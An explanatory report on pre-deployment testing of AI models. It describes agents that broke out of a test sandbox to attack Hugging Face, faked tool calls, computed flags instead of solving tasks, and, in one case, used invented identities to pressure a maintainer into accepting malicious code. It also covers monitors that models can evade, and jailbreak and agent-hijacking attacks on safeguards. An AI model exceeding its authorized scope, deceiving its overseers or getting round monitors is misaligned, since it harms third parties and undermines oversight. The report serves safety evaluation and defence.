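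The agents feared that a scorer would check how they obtained their flags. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so an agent could have submitted a computed flag and passed. The containment failure therefore also made the scores unreliable, since a high score might have shown only that the agents could cheat. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to solve as intended, but OpenAI found that only 22% had never been answered correctly. If the creators' estimate is right, models had already answered some of the impossible tasks correctly by unintended means.

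The agents generally knew they were going too far. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few declined to take part or limited what they did. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none tried. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, agents also faked tool calls, so that the record showed one command while the computer ran another. METR saw only small trials of this technique, but testers can't rely on a record that the agent can alter.

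OpenAI's review suggests that training encouraged some of this behavior. When a tool was missing or broken, agents that probed the surrounding system sometimes completed the task and earned a reward. Such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. A test environment with broken tools and impossible tasks then gave the model many opportunities to use the probing it had learned.

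### Incidents at AISI and elsewhere

AISI had an incident of its own later that month, though no agent escaped from a sandbox. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 attempts by seven models to break into simulated networks. AISI had turned off the developers' cyber classifiers and allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it. In 10 of the attempts, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

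In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. The agents' activity began on July 25, but AISI discovered it only on July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour.

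Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs weren't independent, so these rates of 21% and 3% can't be read as propensities. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and later agents found and reused them. If the first agent had removed them, some of the later actions might not have happened. OpenAI (2026) reports that Sol's run involved an access token that another developer's agent had left in public.

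AISI's setup contributed too. The prompt listed the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but it gave no rules for using the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the task's scope. But AISI saw the same kind of behavior in runs where the agent had everything it needed, so the faulty prompts can't fully explain it.

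The testing company Irregular told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them some. The fictional target in one exercise happened to share its name with a real domain, and a model broke into the real website, apparently taking it for part of the exercise. The break-in harmed the website's owner even if it was a mistake, but a mistake of this kind is poor evidence that a model will knowingly exceed its instructions. Axios reported that, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during pre-deployment tests.

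### What these incidents imply about a released product

Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran a model that nobody outside OpenAI can use, so the scale of the attack is weak evidence of how any product would behave. But Sol is a product, and at least one Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face server. It is unclear how much of that behavior would remain in the version that customers get.

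The deployed version has different instructions and more protections, and it gives the model less time to reason. OpenAI let some ExploitGym agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and those that reasoned longer were more likely to join the message board.

After the incident, OpenAI built a new test of how often a model taking ExploitGym attacks systems outside the task's scope. The company compared the simple, generic system prompt it uses to evaluate research models with the system prompt and harness of Codex, its coding product. A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work. In preliminary experiments, the rate of such attacks with Codex's prompt and harness could fall below 1% of the rate with the generic prompt.

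If that result holds up, instructions and setup account for most of the behavior, and anyone who inferred Codex's behavior from the July incident would be badly wrong. But OpenAI doesn't give a baseline rate, the number of runs or the name of the model it tested, and "can drop" could describe the best of several results. Elsewhere in the report, it cites a similar drop, of more than a hundredfold, for the ChatGPT harness, so it's unclear which product the experiments covered.

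The missing baseline matters. Suppose that agents attacked out-of-scope systems in 50% of baseline runs. One percent of that is 0.5%, and a tester would need about 600 runs with no attacks to be 95% confident that the true rate was no higher. At 0.5%, a batch of 10,000 agents would still include about 50 that attacked something. METR found that 53 agents had posted on the main message board within three hours of its first message, and that over 90% of the agents established there before the attack later took part in the attack. The attack rate for agents working alone could therefore be much lower than the rate for agents that can communicate.

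The result also doesn't apply to everyone who uses the model. A company using the API can supply its own system prompt and harness, which might resemble OpenAI's simple research setup more than Codex. OpenAI's classifiers may still protect that company, but it won't get the reduction that comes from Codex's instructions.

METR investigated independently but didn't check this claim. The effectiveness of safeguards was outside its agreed scope, and its investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication. They thought the cyber classifiers would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they didn't test this. A proper check would let outsiders run the same tasks with all four combinations of the two system prompts and two harnesses, and publish the counts. The results would also show whether the prompt or the harness made the difference.

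### Different settings measure different propensities

In its September 2026 simulations of GPT-6 Astra, AISI turned off the cyber classifiers and gave the model hard security challenges with what looked like internet access. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains that other models simulated the result of every tool call, so none of Astra's commands reached a real system. AISI found that Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than previous OpenAI models had.

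By contrast, OpenAI had reported that in one of its own tests, Astra never went beyond its authorized target, while Sol often did. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) describes another OpenAI test, modeled on the July incident, in which Sol probed neighboring servers 56% of the time and Astra never did.

Both sets of findings can be right. A model might have learned to leave neighboring servers alone but not open-source projects, and a test modeled on a known incident is least likely to reveal a new kind of failure. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that not observing failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

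The propensity these tests measure depends on the setting and the protections in place. Let *p* be the chance that a model attempts an out-of-scope attack in a given setting, and *d* the chance that the protections stop the attempt. The chance that the model attempts an attack and it gets through is *p*(1 − *d*). The task, system prompt, harness and time allowed mainly affect *p*, while classifiers and other checks on the model's actions mainly affect *d*.

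AISI's simulations estimate *p* for a hard task without a classifier. This estimate helps testers decide how much containment a test needs and judge how much harm the model might do if a classifier failed. OpenAI's re-test estimates how far *p* falls when the model has production instructions. Neither measures *p*(1 − *d*) for the product, which a customer would want to know.

OpenAI has some evidence about *d*. Codex has an optional auto-review mode, in which another model checks risky tool calls before they run. OpenAI tested this mode on recorded runs from the Hugging Face incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. But a recording can't show what an agent would have done after being blocked, and these agents were very persistent. If a reviewer stops 90% of attempts and an agent makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets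 through is about 88%. To be effective, the reviewer has to end the run or call a human after the first few attempts.

One weakness of simulations is that a model may notice its environment is fake. It might then attack more freely, since nobody can get hurt, or behave better because it suspects a test. Even in AISI's real incident, the evidence was mixed on whether the agents understood that their actions were real. AISI's result is best read as showing that Astra will attempt such attacks under some conditions. How often it would do so in real work is still unknown.

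### Containment since July

OpenAI had relied too heavily on one boundary. Its agents had no direct internet access, but they shared a server that did. The company now requires high-risk model code to run inside virtual machines, which imitate separate computers, with one set of network controls around each sandbox and an independent set around the whole cluster. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services, so that breaking into one no longer provides a way out. It uses its own models to search for remaining weaknesses.

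It is sensible to check a sandbox for weaknesses before the test, because testers often underestimate how much an agent can learn from inside it. In April 2026 AISI reported placing OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, as well as one of the human operators.

AISI now requires testers to justify internet access for each evaluation, and it is adding detailed network controls to its simulated networks. It also checks that each task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route. These checks should make the agents less likely to cheat, and they also improve the measurement.

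Testers need to monitor models while a test is running. AISI is introducing live monitors that can flag or block out-of-scope actions, replacing the general security monitoring that took three days to detect its incident. OpenAI has extended automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions to training and evaluations of its frontier models. It calculates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

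That estimate is encouraging, but it was made in hindsight, and the July agents wrote down their plans quite openly. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to. Monitors that read a model's reasoning may therefore become less reliable as models become more dangerous to test. Records of network traffic and commands, stored where the agent can't reach them, don't depend on what the model reveals in its reasoning.

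An alert helps only if someone acts on it. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and those who receive the most serious alerts can end the experiment. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. That rule would probably have stopped the June run, because the activity behind its alert was real.

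Outside testers need the same arrangements. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it agrees on scope with them, handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and sets conditions for stopping a run. Developers and testers should settle these terms and decide who is on call before testing starts, since a tester may be the first to see an agent attacking another organization.

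### Which protections can stay on

A protection spoils a capability measurement if it interferes with the work the test is meant to measure. For example, a classifier that blocks exploits would spoil a hacking test, but a firewall around the test network would not, as long as everything the model needs is inside the network.

| Protection | Likely effect on the capability score | Use during the test |
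|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Lowers it wherever the model refuses | Remove it if refusals are frequent |
| Cyber or biology classifiers | Lower it by blocking the task itself | Let them log but not block |
| Network isolation | Lowers it only if the model needs something from outside | Keep on, with tools supplied inside |
| Separate sandboxes without shared services | None, unless the test is meant to measure teamwork | Keep on |
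| Logs outside the agent's reach | None | Keep on |
| Live monitor that stops out-of-scope actions | Small if it rarely stops legitimate work | Keep on and count the stopped runs |
| Instructions about scope | Probably small, but worth checking | Keep for capability tests, vary for propensity tests |

A classifier that logs but doesn't block can run during a test without affecting the score, and its log shows which parts of a successful attack it would have caught. The log can't show whether the model would have found a way around a real block, so logging doesn't replace an attack on the deployed product.

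Internet access is the hardest case because real attackers have it. Testers can copy the necessary tools and documentation into the sandbox in advance and give each agent its own read-only copy. Some models would do better with the live internet, so the score is a somewhat looser lower bound on their ability, which is usually acceptable. If a test requires live access, testers can allow a short list of destinations and have someone watch the run.

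If a monitor stops some runs, testers can treat them like refusals and report the range of scores that could have resulted if those runs had finished. Leaving them out may discard the runs in which the model was most resourceful.

Instructions about scope are easy to add, and OpenAI's re-test suggests that they may greatly reduce unwanted attacks. They could also make a model too cautious to try legitimate approaches. Testers can check for this by running a sample of solvable tasks with and without the instructions and comparing the scores.

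Propensity tests should not include a warning, because it would change the behavior under study. Testers who want to see what a model attempts with few restraints should use a simulation like AISI's, where the model's commands have no real effects. Capability tests usually need real software, since a simulated computer can't show whether an exploit works. The case for strict isolation is strongest for tests on real software, such as AISI's Zero Energy.

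## Testing the production configuration, whole and layer by layer

Red teamers attack the production configuration to find out how hard it is to get dangerous help from the released product. They attack it as a whole, the way an outsider would, and also with some layers switched off to see how well the remaining layers work.

### The case for attacking the system

*A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a model, a product and a system. The model is the trained neural network. The product is an application that uses the model, often with tools. The system also includes everything around the running product, such as monitoring, engineering staff and users. Wang and colleagues, who work at the data company Scale AI, want red teamers to prioritize the safety of the system over the robustness of the model.

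They argue, in part, that tools can make a safe model dangerous. Saving a sensitive picture on the user's own computer may be harmless, for example, but emailing it to the wrong person is not. They also cite a survey of more than 200 safety evaluations, most of which tested the model but not how people would use it.

They also argue that a system has defenses a bare model lacks. The developer of a hosted product can ban a user or patch a weakness, so a safeguard that fails may soon work again. These defenses help more when an attacker needs many exchanges. If someone needs weeks of troubleshooting, a ban on the third day prevents most of the harm. OpenAI reasons similarly about biology. It worries less about a single response getting past one layer because it expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help with several steps.

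That is plausible for a novice trying to grow a known pathogen. It is less convincing for an expert who is missing one detail, or in cybersecurity, where a single working exploit can cause damage before anyone reviews the account. Wang and colleagues accept this limit and recommend bans mainly for harm that builds up over many requests. When one answer is enough to cause harm, the model's own refusals and real-time blocking matter much more.

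Scores for the model alone can also make a deployed system look more or less safe than it is. OpenAI ran a fixed set of jailbreak prompts against its models without their production safeguards. GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk biology prompts, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8%. OpenAI's attacker models had written the prompts specifically to get past GPT models, and Sol's users also face classifiers, so its low score greatly overstates how easily they could get dangerous help. Astra's score is reassuring about its refusals but doesn't measure whether its classifiers work.

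### Four months on OpenAI's biological safeguards

In May 2025, AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those for GPT-5 and for ChatGPT Agent, a product in which the model operates a computer for the user. The work continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI was looking for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes AISI's unusually deep access.

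| What AISI received | How it helps |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only models | Testers can see what the classifiers do when the model doesn't refuse |
| Prototype safeguards | OpenAI can fix weaknesses before release |
| OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse | Testers can tell a missed violation from an answer the policy allows |
| The written reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors | Testers can see why a monitor let something through |
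| Selected layers switched off | Testers can attack one component at a time |
| Account bans switched off | Testers can continue after setting off many flags |

AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked it again. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special test configurations in response to what AISI found.

AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI fixed some of the problems by changing the product's engineering and others by correcting how its systems enforced its policies. It also gave its classifiers focused training where they had performed poorly. It then tested its monitors against the universal jailbreaks AISI had found, some by hand and some with automated tools.

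OpenAI said that testing the whole product was especially useful. AISI found several configuration faults that let harmful content into or out of the product without triggering moderation. A team that tested only the classifier, on a set of dangerous texts, could have given it a perfect score and missed these faults, because a classifier can't block content that never reaches it.

OpenAI also reports AISI's view that the full moderation system became substantially stronger. Near the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak and set off many moderation flags while developing one. An ordinary attacker who set off that many flags would probably lose their account before finishing.

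This is good evidence that attacks became harder, but AISI could apparently still find them. OpenAI doesn't say how many flags the late attacks triggered, how long they took, or how many still worked when the period ended. The exercise also didn't test the bans, because they were turned off. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute had in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards, but refers readers to the companies for the findings, so the public knows about the improvement mainly from OpenAI.

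### Why a classifier test needs a model that doesn't refuse

The helpful-only models are useful for testing safeguards, even though no customer would use one, because a model's refusals can hide a classifier's mistakes.

Suppose testers send 1,000 dangerous requests to a product that has refusal training and an output classifier. The model refuses 950, so the classifier checks only 50 harmful answers. It blocks 40 and misses 10. The product gave harmful help only 1% of the time, but the classifier missed 20% of the harmful answers it checked. With only 50 answers, that 20% is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way.

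If the testers swap in a helpful-only model that answers every request, the classifier has to judge 1,000 harmful answers and, at the same 20% miss rate, lets about 200 through. The testers then know the rate to within about 2.5 percentage points, and the developer has 200 mistakes to study instead of 10. They also know that if someone found a jailbreak that reliably defeated the refusals, the product would give harmful help about 20% of the time.

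The helpful-only model matters less for testing an input classifier, which reads the request before the model answers. Testers who can see the classifier's decisions can count its misses even if the model then refuses. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave government testers direct access to its classifiers' scores while they attacked the safeguards on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. A score is more useful than "blocked" because it shows whether a failed attack came close to succeeding.

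Anthropic gave the testers versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected version and then refine it against increasingly strong defenses. They also used helpful-only models to judge how harmful the extracted answers were. A jailbreak sometimes produces a confused answer of little use to an attacker, and comparing it with a helpful-only model's answer to the same question shows how much worse the jailbroken answer is.

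One universal jailbreak from this work led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of patching that attack. When several attacks succeed for the same reason, a redesign can stop all of them, as well as untried attacks that exploit the same weakness. But testers can't easily tell that attacks share a cause if they see only whether the finished product refuses or answers.

Activation classifiers, a newer kind of safeguard, make helpful-only models less reliable stand-ins for the production model. OpenAI has used them since GPT-5.6 to monitor a model's internal activity for signs that it is about to produce harmful content. If they detect such signs, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to block it. OpenAI trains these classifiers separately for each model because patterns of activity differ between models. A helpful-only version has different weights,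 so its patterns may differ too, and a classifier trained on the production model may miss harmful answers that it would catch in production. Testers should therefore confirm any misses on the production weights, using jailbreaks to get past the refusals.

### How two apparently useless flaws broke ChatGPT Agent

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's US counterpart, tested ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. Early access helped CAISI understand how the product worked, and it later attacked the released version. Its team included experts in conventional cybersecurity and in the security of AI agents.

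They found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in the product. At first they thought the product's other security measures would stop attackers from exploiting them. Then they combined the vulnerabilities with agent hijacking. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, defines agent hijacking as putting malicious instructions into data that an agent may read, so that the agent takes harmful actions its user didn't intend.

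The combined attack got past several of OpenAI's AI-based protections and worked about half the time. In some circumstances, it would have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites the user had logged in to. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

A test of the bare model would have missed this because the vulnerabilities were in the software around the model. A bare model has no browser session to take over and no logged-in accounts to misuse. Testers might still have learned that the model sometimes followed malicious instructions, but not what an attacker could gain from that. In a conventional security test, testers could have found the two vulnerabilities but dismissed them as harmless, as CAISI first did.

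OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts the 50% figure is based on. If there were 20, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The exact rate matters little here, since an attacker who can target many users doesn't need to succeed every time.

Models have since become much better at resisting hijacking. OpenAI reports that Astra withstood 99.79% of such attacks in its tests, up from 96.23%, so successful attacks became about 18 times rarer. That makes an exploit like CAISI's harder to complete, but the score doesn't cover flaws in the surrounding software. The attacks also came from OpenAI's own automated attacker, and NIST warns that red teaming can find new weaknesses even in systems that resist all known attacks.

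Outside testers can also find design flaws in a product without fully breaking it. VentureBeat reports that FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT Agent and found only three partial vulnerabilities. But FAR.AI criticized the product for relying heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure if an attacker got around it. A product can have this weakness and still do well in a short test, because testers who don't get past the monitor may not discover that the other layers are poor.

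### What an attack costs, and how privileged access distorts the answer

Testers with extra access find flaws faster because they know what the policy forbids, can see why an attack failed, and don't have to open a new account after every ban. Extra access makes sense when the aim is to fix as many problems as possible before release, but the results overstate how easily an outsider would find the same flaws. OpenAI makes this point about AISI's work, noting that real attackers couldn't see the monitors' reasoning and could be banned.

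Red teams therefore need to report the resources an attack required as well as whether it worked. Wang and colleagues illustrate why a success rate alone is a poor measure. If a red team tries one jailbreak, succeeds and stops, it reports a 100% failure rate for the safeguards. If it also tries 99 that don't work, it reports 1%, even though the product is equally vulnerable.

Bans can make a jailbreak much harder to develop. If developing one takes *N* attempts, a share *f* of them are flagged, and the developer bans an account after *k* flags, the attacker needs about *Nf*/*k* accounts. With 2,000 attempts, half of them flagged, and a ban after 25 flags, the attacker needs 40 accounts. These are hard to get if each one requires proof of identity, but easy if an email address is enough. The estimate assumes that the developer bans accounts promptly and doesn't link them to one another.

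Even if bans were off during the test, a developer can estimate how much they would have hindered an attacker. It can run the testers' saved messages through its normal enforcement rules and see when it would have closed the account. This will probably overstate the effect of bans, because an attacker who risked a ban would be more careful than testers who didn't. A better check is to finish with a round in which new testers use ordinary accounts, get no inside information, and face real bans. They should record their hours, attempts, flags and lost accounts.

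Finding a jailbreak also takes more effort than using one. Someone who copies a finished jailbreak from the internet skips the thousands of failed attempts behind it, and may get the answers they want before setting off many flags. The large number of flags in AISI's late attacks came from developing them, so that result is more reassuring about attackers who have to find their own jailbreaks. Against a published jailbreak, the developer has to rely more on finding and fixing it quickly. OpenAI runs a round-the-clock response program for this purpose.

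Specialists can quickly bypass the safeguards of even a well-protected product. In *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, Digital Watch reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. It elicited prohibited content for every malicious request that OpenAI supplied, including in long agentic tasks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's red team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, probably in the same test.

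Six hours is less than a day's work, but few people have the skills of AISI's team, and the newspaper didn't report what access they had. An ordinary criminal might need weeks or never succeed. But a popular product faces far more attackers than any red team has members, and they can keep trying for months. Privileged access makes attacks look easier than they would be for one outsider, but a short test by a few people underestimates what all outsiders could achieve collectively. Nobody has published a reliable way to correct for both effects.

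### From single layers to the full system

Wang and colleagues recommend testing safeguards both separately and in realistic conditions, because a strong safeguard can hide a weakness in another. If the refusal training and the classifier miss the same requests, adding the classifier blocks no additional requests. A team with several weeks can start by testing single layers and build up to the whole system.

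| Stage | Typical setup | What testers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Single layers | A helpful-only model with one classifier on, or the ordinary model with all classifiers off | How often each layer fails without help |
| Pairs | The ordinary model with one classifier on, or a helpful-only model with two | Whether the same attack defeats both |
| Full system | An ordinary account with every tool, monitor and ban in place | Whether content can bypass a layer, and what an attack costs |
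| Re-test | The repaired system | Whether the repair works and whether it has caused new problems |

Testing single layers first makes later results easier to interpret. When an attack on the full system fails, an outsider can't tell which layer stopped it. The attack may have got past the classifier and failed only because the model refused, in which case one better prompt could defeat the whole system. Testers who already know which attacks defeat each layer also know which ones to try combining.

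Red teams test layers in pairs because an attack that beats each layer separately may not beat both together. The change that gets a request past a classifier might leave the model unable to understand the request or more likely to refuse it. One trick can also work on both layers because they were trained on similar examples. OpenAI tries to avoid this by training Astra to refuse dangerous biology requests separately from training the classifiers. Testing pairs shows a red team whether such a precaution worked and provides data for estimating how layer failure rates combine.

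The number of pairs grows quickly, from six pairs with four layers to 15 pairs with six layers. Testers don't have to give every pair equal time, because two layers that judge the same text are more likely to share a weakness than, say, an output classifier and an identity check.

The full-system stage should use the product's real interface and tools, because configuration faults like the ones AISI found exist only there. It should also last long enough for slower defenses, such as account reviews, to take effect. A team with only a few days should skip the earlier stages and start here. It will have more trouble explaining why attacks fail, but any attack that succeeds will expose a real weakness in the product.

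After each repair, testers should repeat the old attacks, try variations on them, and look for new ones. A patch that blocks only the exact attack in the report will pass the first check but may fail against variations. Testers should also send the repaired system harmless requests on the same subject, because the easiest way to stop an attack is to block everything that resembles it. If the developer changes several layers between tests, testers also need to repeat the single-layer tests, because the earlier results no longer describe the product.

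### Safeguard testing in late 2026

OpenAI's account of its work on GPT-6 Astra shows how much larger these tests have become. Its automated search for universal jailbreaks attacked the model and its safeguards together, and the search had access to the model's reasoning and OpenAI's internal policies. One part of the search used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours to run Astra, equivalent to running 1,000 GPUs for more than eight days. The estimate excludes the computing for the attacking models.

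The search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Previously reported cyber jailbreaks no longer produced working exploits on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits from known vulnerabilities. Systematic variations on known attacks also failed to produce any.

OpenAI also hired four private red-teaming firms, which worked through a special interface that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attack. This is a useful compromise between full inside access and none, because the testers can locate a weakness without anyone switching off a layer. It doesn't completely replace single-layer tests, though, since an attack that an earlier layer stops may never reach a later one.

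None of the four firms found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, an attack had to get the model to produce content that the policy forbids and leave it skilled enough to do the task. This standard is sensible because a jailbroken model that can no longer write a working exploit is much less dangerous. But weaker jailbreaks could still exist, and OpenAI doesn't say how many hours the firms spent or whether they started before or after it had fixed the jailbreaks from its own search. If they started before the fixes, they missed flaws that testers with deeper access could find, whereas a later start would make their failure better evidence that the fixes worked.

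SecureBio tested the safeguarded Astra with BioTIER, its set of harmful and harmless biology prompts. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for Sol. The share of harmless requests that went unanswered also rose, from 1% to 4.7%. BioTIER uses direct requests, so these figures don't measure how well the safeguards would resist a determined attacker.

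These results didn't fully carry over to the next release. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) less than 11 weeks after Astra's. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance get worse in the new models and adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests, which partly fixed the problem. New training can weaken protections that worked in the previous model, so a developer has to repeat its safeguard tests for every release, even a minor one.

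Testers also have to check that a layer works everywhere the product is available. Testing only ChatGPT, for example, would miss two limitations of Astra's monitoring for misaligned behavior. The monitoring doesn't run on one of OpenAI's older programming interfaces, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. For some requests through a newer interface, the monitor can send an alert but can't connect the requests into one session or pause that session automatically.

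The type of account can matter even more. With default access, Astra completed 2.4% of OpenAI's tasks that involve writing an exploit to prove that a vulnerability is real. With Daybreak Blue, the access level for vetted security teams, it completed 92%. OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security to use Daybreak Blue. Because attackers have a strong reason to steal a vetted account, red teamers should attack those login protections and the vetting process as thoroughly as the classifiers.

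## Combining the results in a release decision

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to combine two sets of results. The safeguards-off tests show whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. If it has, attacks on the production configuration show whether those safeguards are good enough.

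The capability result comes first because it determines how good the safeguards have to be. Classifiers that miss 5% of dangerous answers may be acceptable for a model that knows little virology, but they are much harder to accept for one that could help a novice grow a dangerous virus.

### From a threshold to a decision

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template for an imaginary developer, sets out the usual steps. The developer defines tiers of risk for each kind of harm and states in advance which safeguards each tier requires. After testing, it works out which tier the model has reached and whether the safeguards are effective enough for that tier, with a margin for uncertainty. If the remaining risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. METR drew the template mainly from European rules and doesn't present it as the best available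 practice.

One of METR's sample tiers covers a model that succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. Outsiders could test a model against a threshold that specific. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity leaves more to judgment. According to OpenAI, a model meets it if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems", but a test score can't determine how many systems count as "many". A model also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

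A capability test just before launch may come too late, because some thresholds also apply to use inside the company. At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards even when only its own staff use the model. METR's template includes quick tests during development, for example after each later phase of training and before the model gets new tools.

### What three companies test and who decides

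OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all measure capability first and judge the safeguards against it, but they don't all test the same versions.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | Ordinary model for the lower biology threshold, helpful-only model as well for the higher one, vetted users' access for some cyber tests | Helpful-only model where refusals would lower biology scores, no cyber classifiers in cyber tests | Model with extra software and tools of the kind attackers might add |
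| Safeguard test | Refusals and monitors separately, then attacks on both together | Attacks on versions from unprotected to fully protected | Tests of the safeguards, which feed into a safety case |
| Final decision | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance body that reviews the safety case |

The Google DeepMind column follows the company's Frontier Safety Framework as of September 2025. Anthropic's decision-makers are those named in its 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists later changes to the governance and review of risk reports.

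For the High threshold in biology, which concerns help for novices, OpenAI counts every refusal by the ordinary model as a correct answer. This gives the highest score the model could have had with full compliance. On 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, below OpenAI's limit of 80%. Counting refusals as correct raised the score to 90%, above the limit. Those figures imply 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and six mistakes, so excluding the refusals would give 86%, also above the limit.

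This method makes a model that refuses more look more capable. OpenAI attributes the very large jumps in some of Astra's scores mostly to its safety training. This effect hardly matters if a model is clearly above the capability threshold anyway, but for a model near the threshold, testing a helpful-only version would measure its capability much more accurately.

OpenAI tests a helpful-only version against the Critical threshold in biology, which concerns novel threats. It ran three new tests on both versions of Astra. In one, on predicting how mutations affect a human protein, the ordinary model scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35, against a threshold of 0.60. The helpful-only version scored slightly higher on the other two, and neither version reached the threshold on any of the three. Since neither version scored higher on every test, it makes sense to run both and use the higher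 score. The thresholds are less reliable than the scores, because OpenAI calls them preliminary and set them partly by surveying 14 outside experts.

In cybersecurity, the choice of version mattered less. Before the launch, OpenAI published exploit results from its vetted Daybreak Blue access level, which still has some protections. Those results were enough to show that Astra was dangerous, but OpenAI would have needed a helpful-only version to show that it was not. Anthropic removes more protections from the start, and its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes it as standard to run cyber evaluations without the cyber safeguards that ship with released models.

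At all three companies, the people who make the final decision work for the company that wants to sell the model. Each company also writes its own thresholds and can change them. Anthropic's August report lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A developer can have good reasons for an update, such as a test that has become too easy, but anyone comparing successive reports has to check whether the thresholds changed between them.

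### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer tests a model on a hacking task. A helpful-only version of the model succeeds in 60% of attempts. Attacks get past the released model's refusal training 8% of the time and past its classifiers 5% of the time. The developer wants to know how often an attacker would succeed against the full product.

Let *s* be the success rate without safeguards, *m* the share of attacks that get past the refusal training, and *c* the share of those that also get past the classifiers. The chance that an attempt succeeds is *P* = *s* × *m* × *c*.

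The classifiers' 5% miss rate is an average over all attacks, so it doesn't determine *c*. If the two layers fail independently, the classifiers also miss 5% of the attacks that beat the refusal training, and *P* is 0.60 × 0.08 × 0.05, or 0.24%. In the worst case, every attack that the classifiers miss also beats the refusal training, so 5% of all attacks get through both layers. That makes *c* 0.05 / 0.08, or 62.5%, and *P* 3%.

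Over *n* independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ. The table adds a case between the two extremes.

| Attacks past refusals that also pass classifiers (*c*) | Success per attempt | Over 10 attempts | Over 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent failures) | 0.24% | 2% | 21% |
| 20% (some overlap) | 0.96% | 9% | 62% |
| 62.5% (complete overlap) | 3% | 26% | 95% |

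A developer that tested each layer alone would get the same 8% and 5% in every row, so it couldn't tell whether a persistent attacker had a 21% or a 95% chance of success.

With complete overlap and 100 attempts, halving the model's skill to 30% or halving the classifiers' miss rate would lower the attacker's chance only from 95% to 78%. Cutting the attempts to 10 would lower it to 26%, and removing the overlap would lower it to 21%. The overlap between the layers and the number of attempts therefore matter as much as either headline score, and a developer that reports only the headline scores omits two of the four inputs to the calculation.

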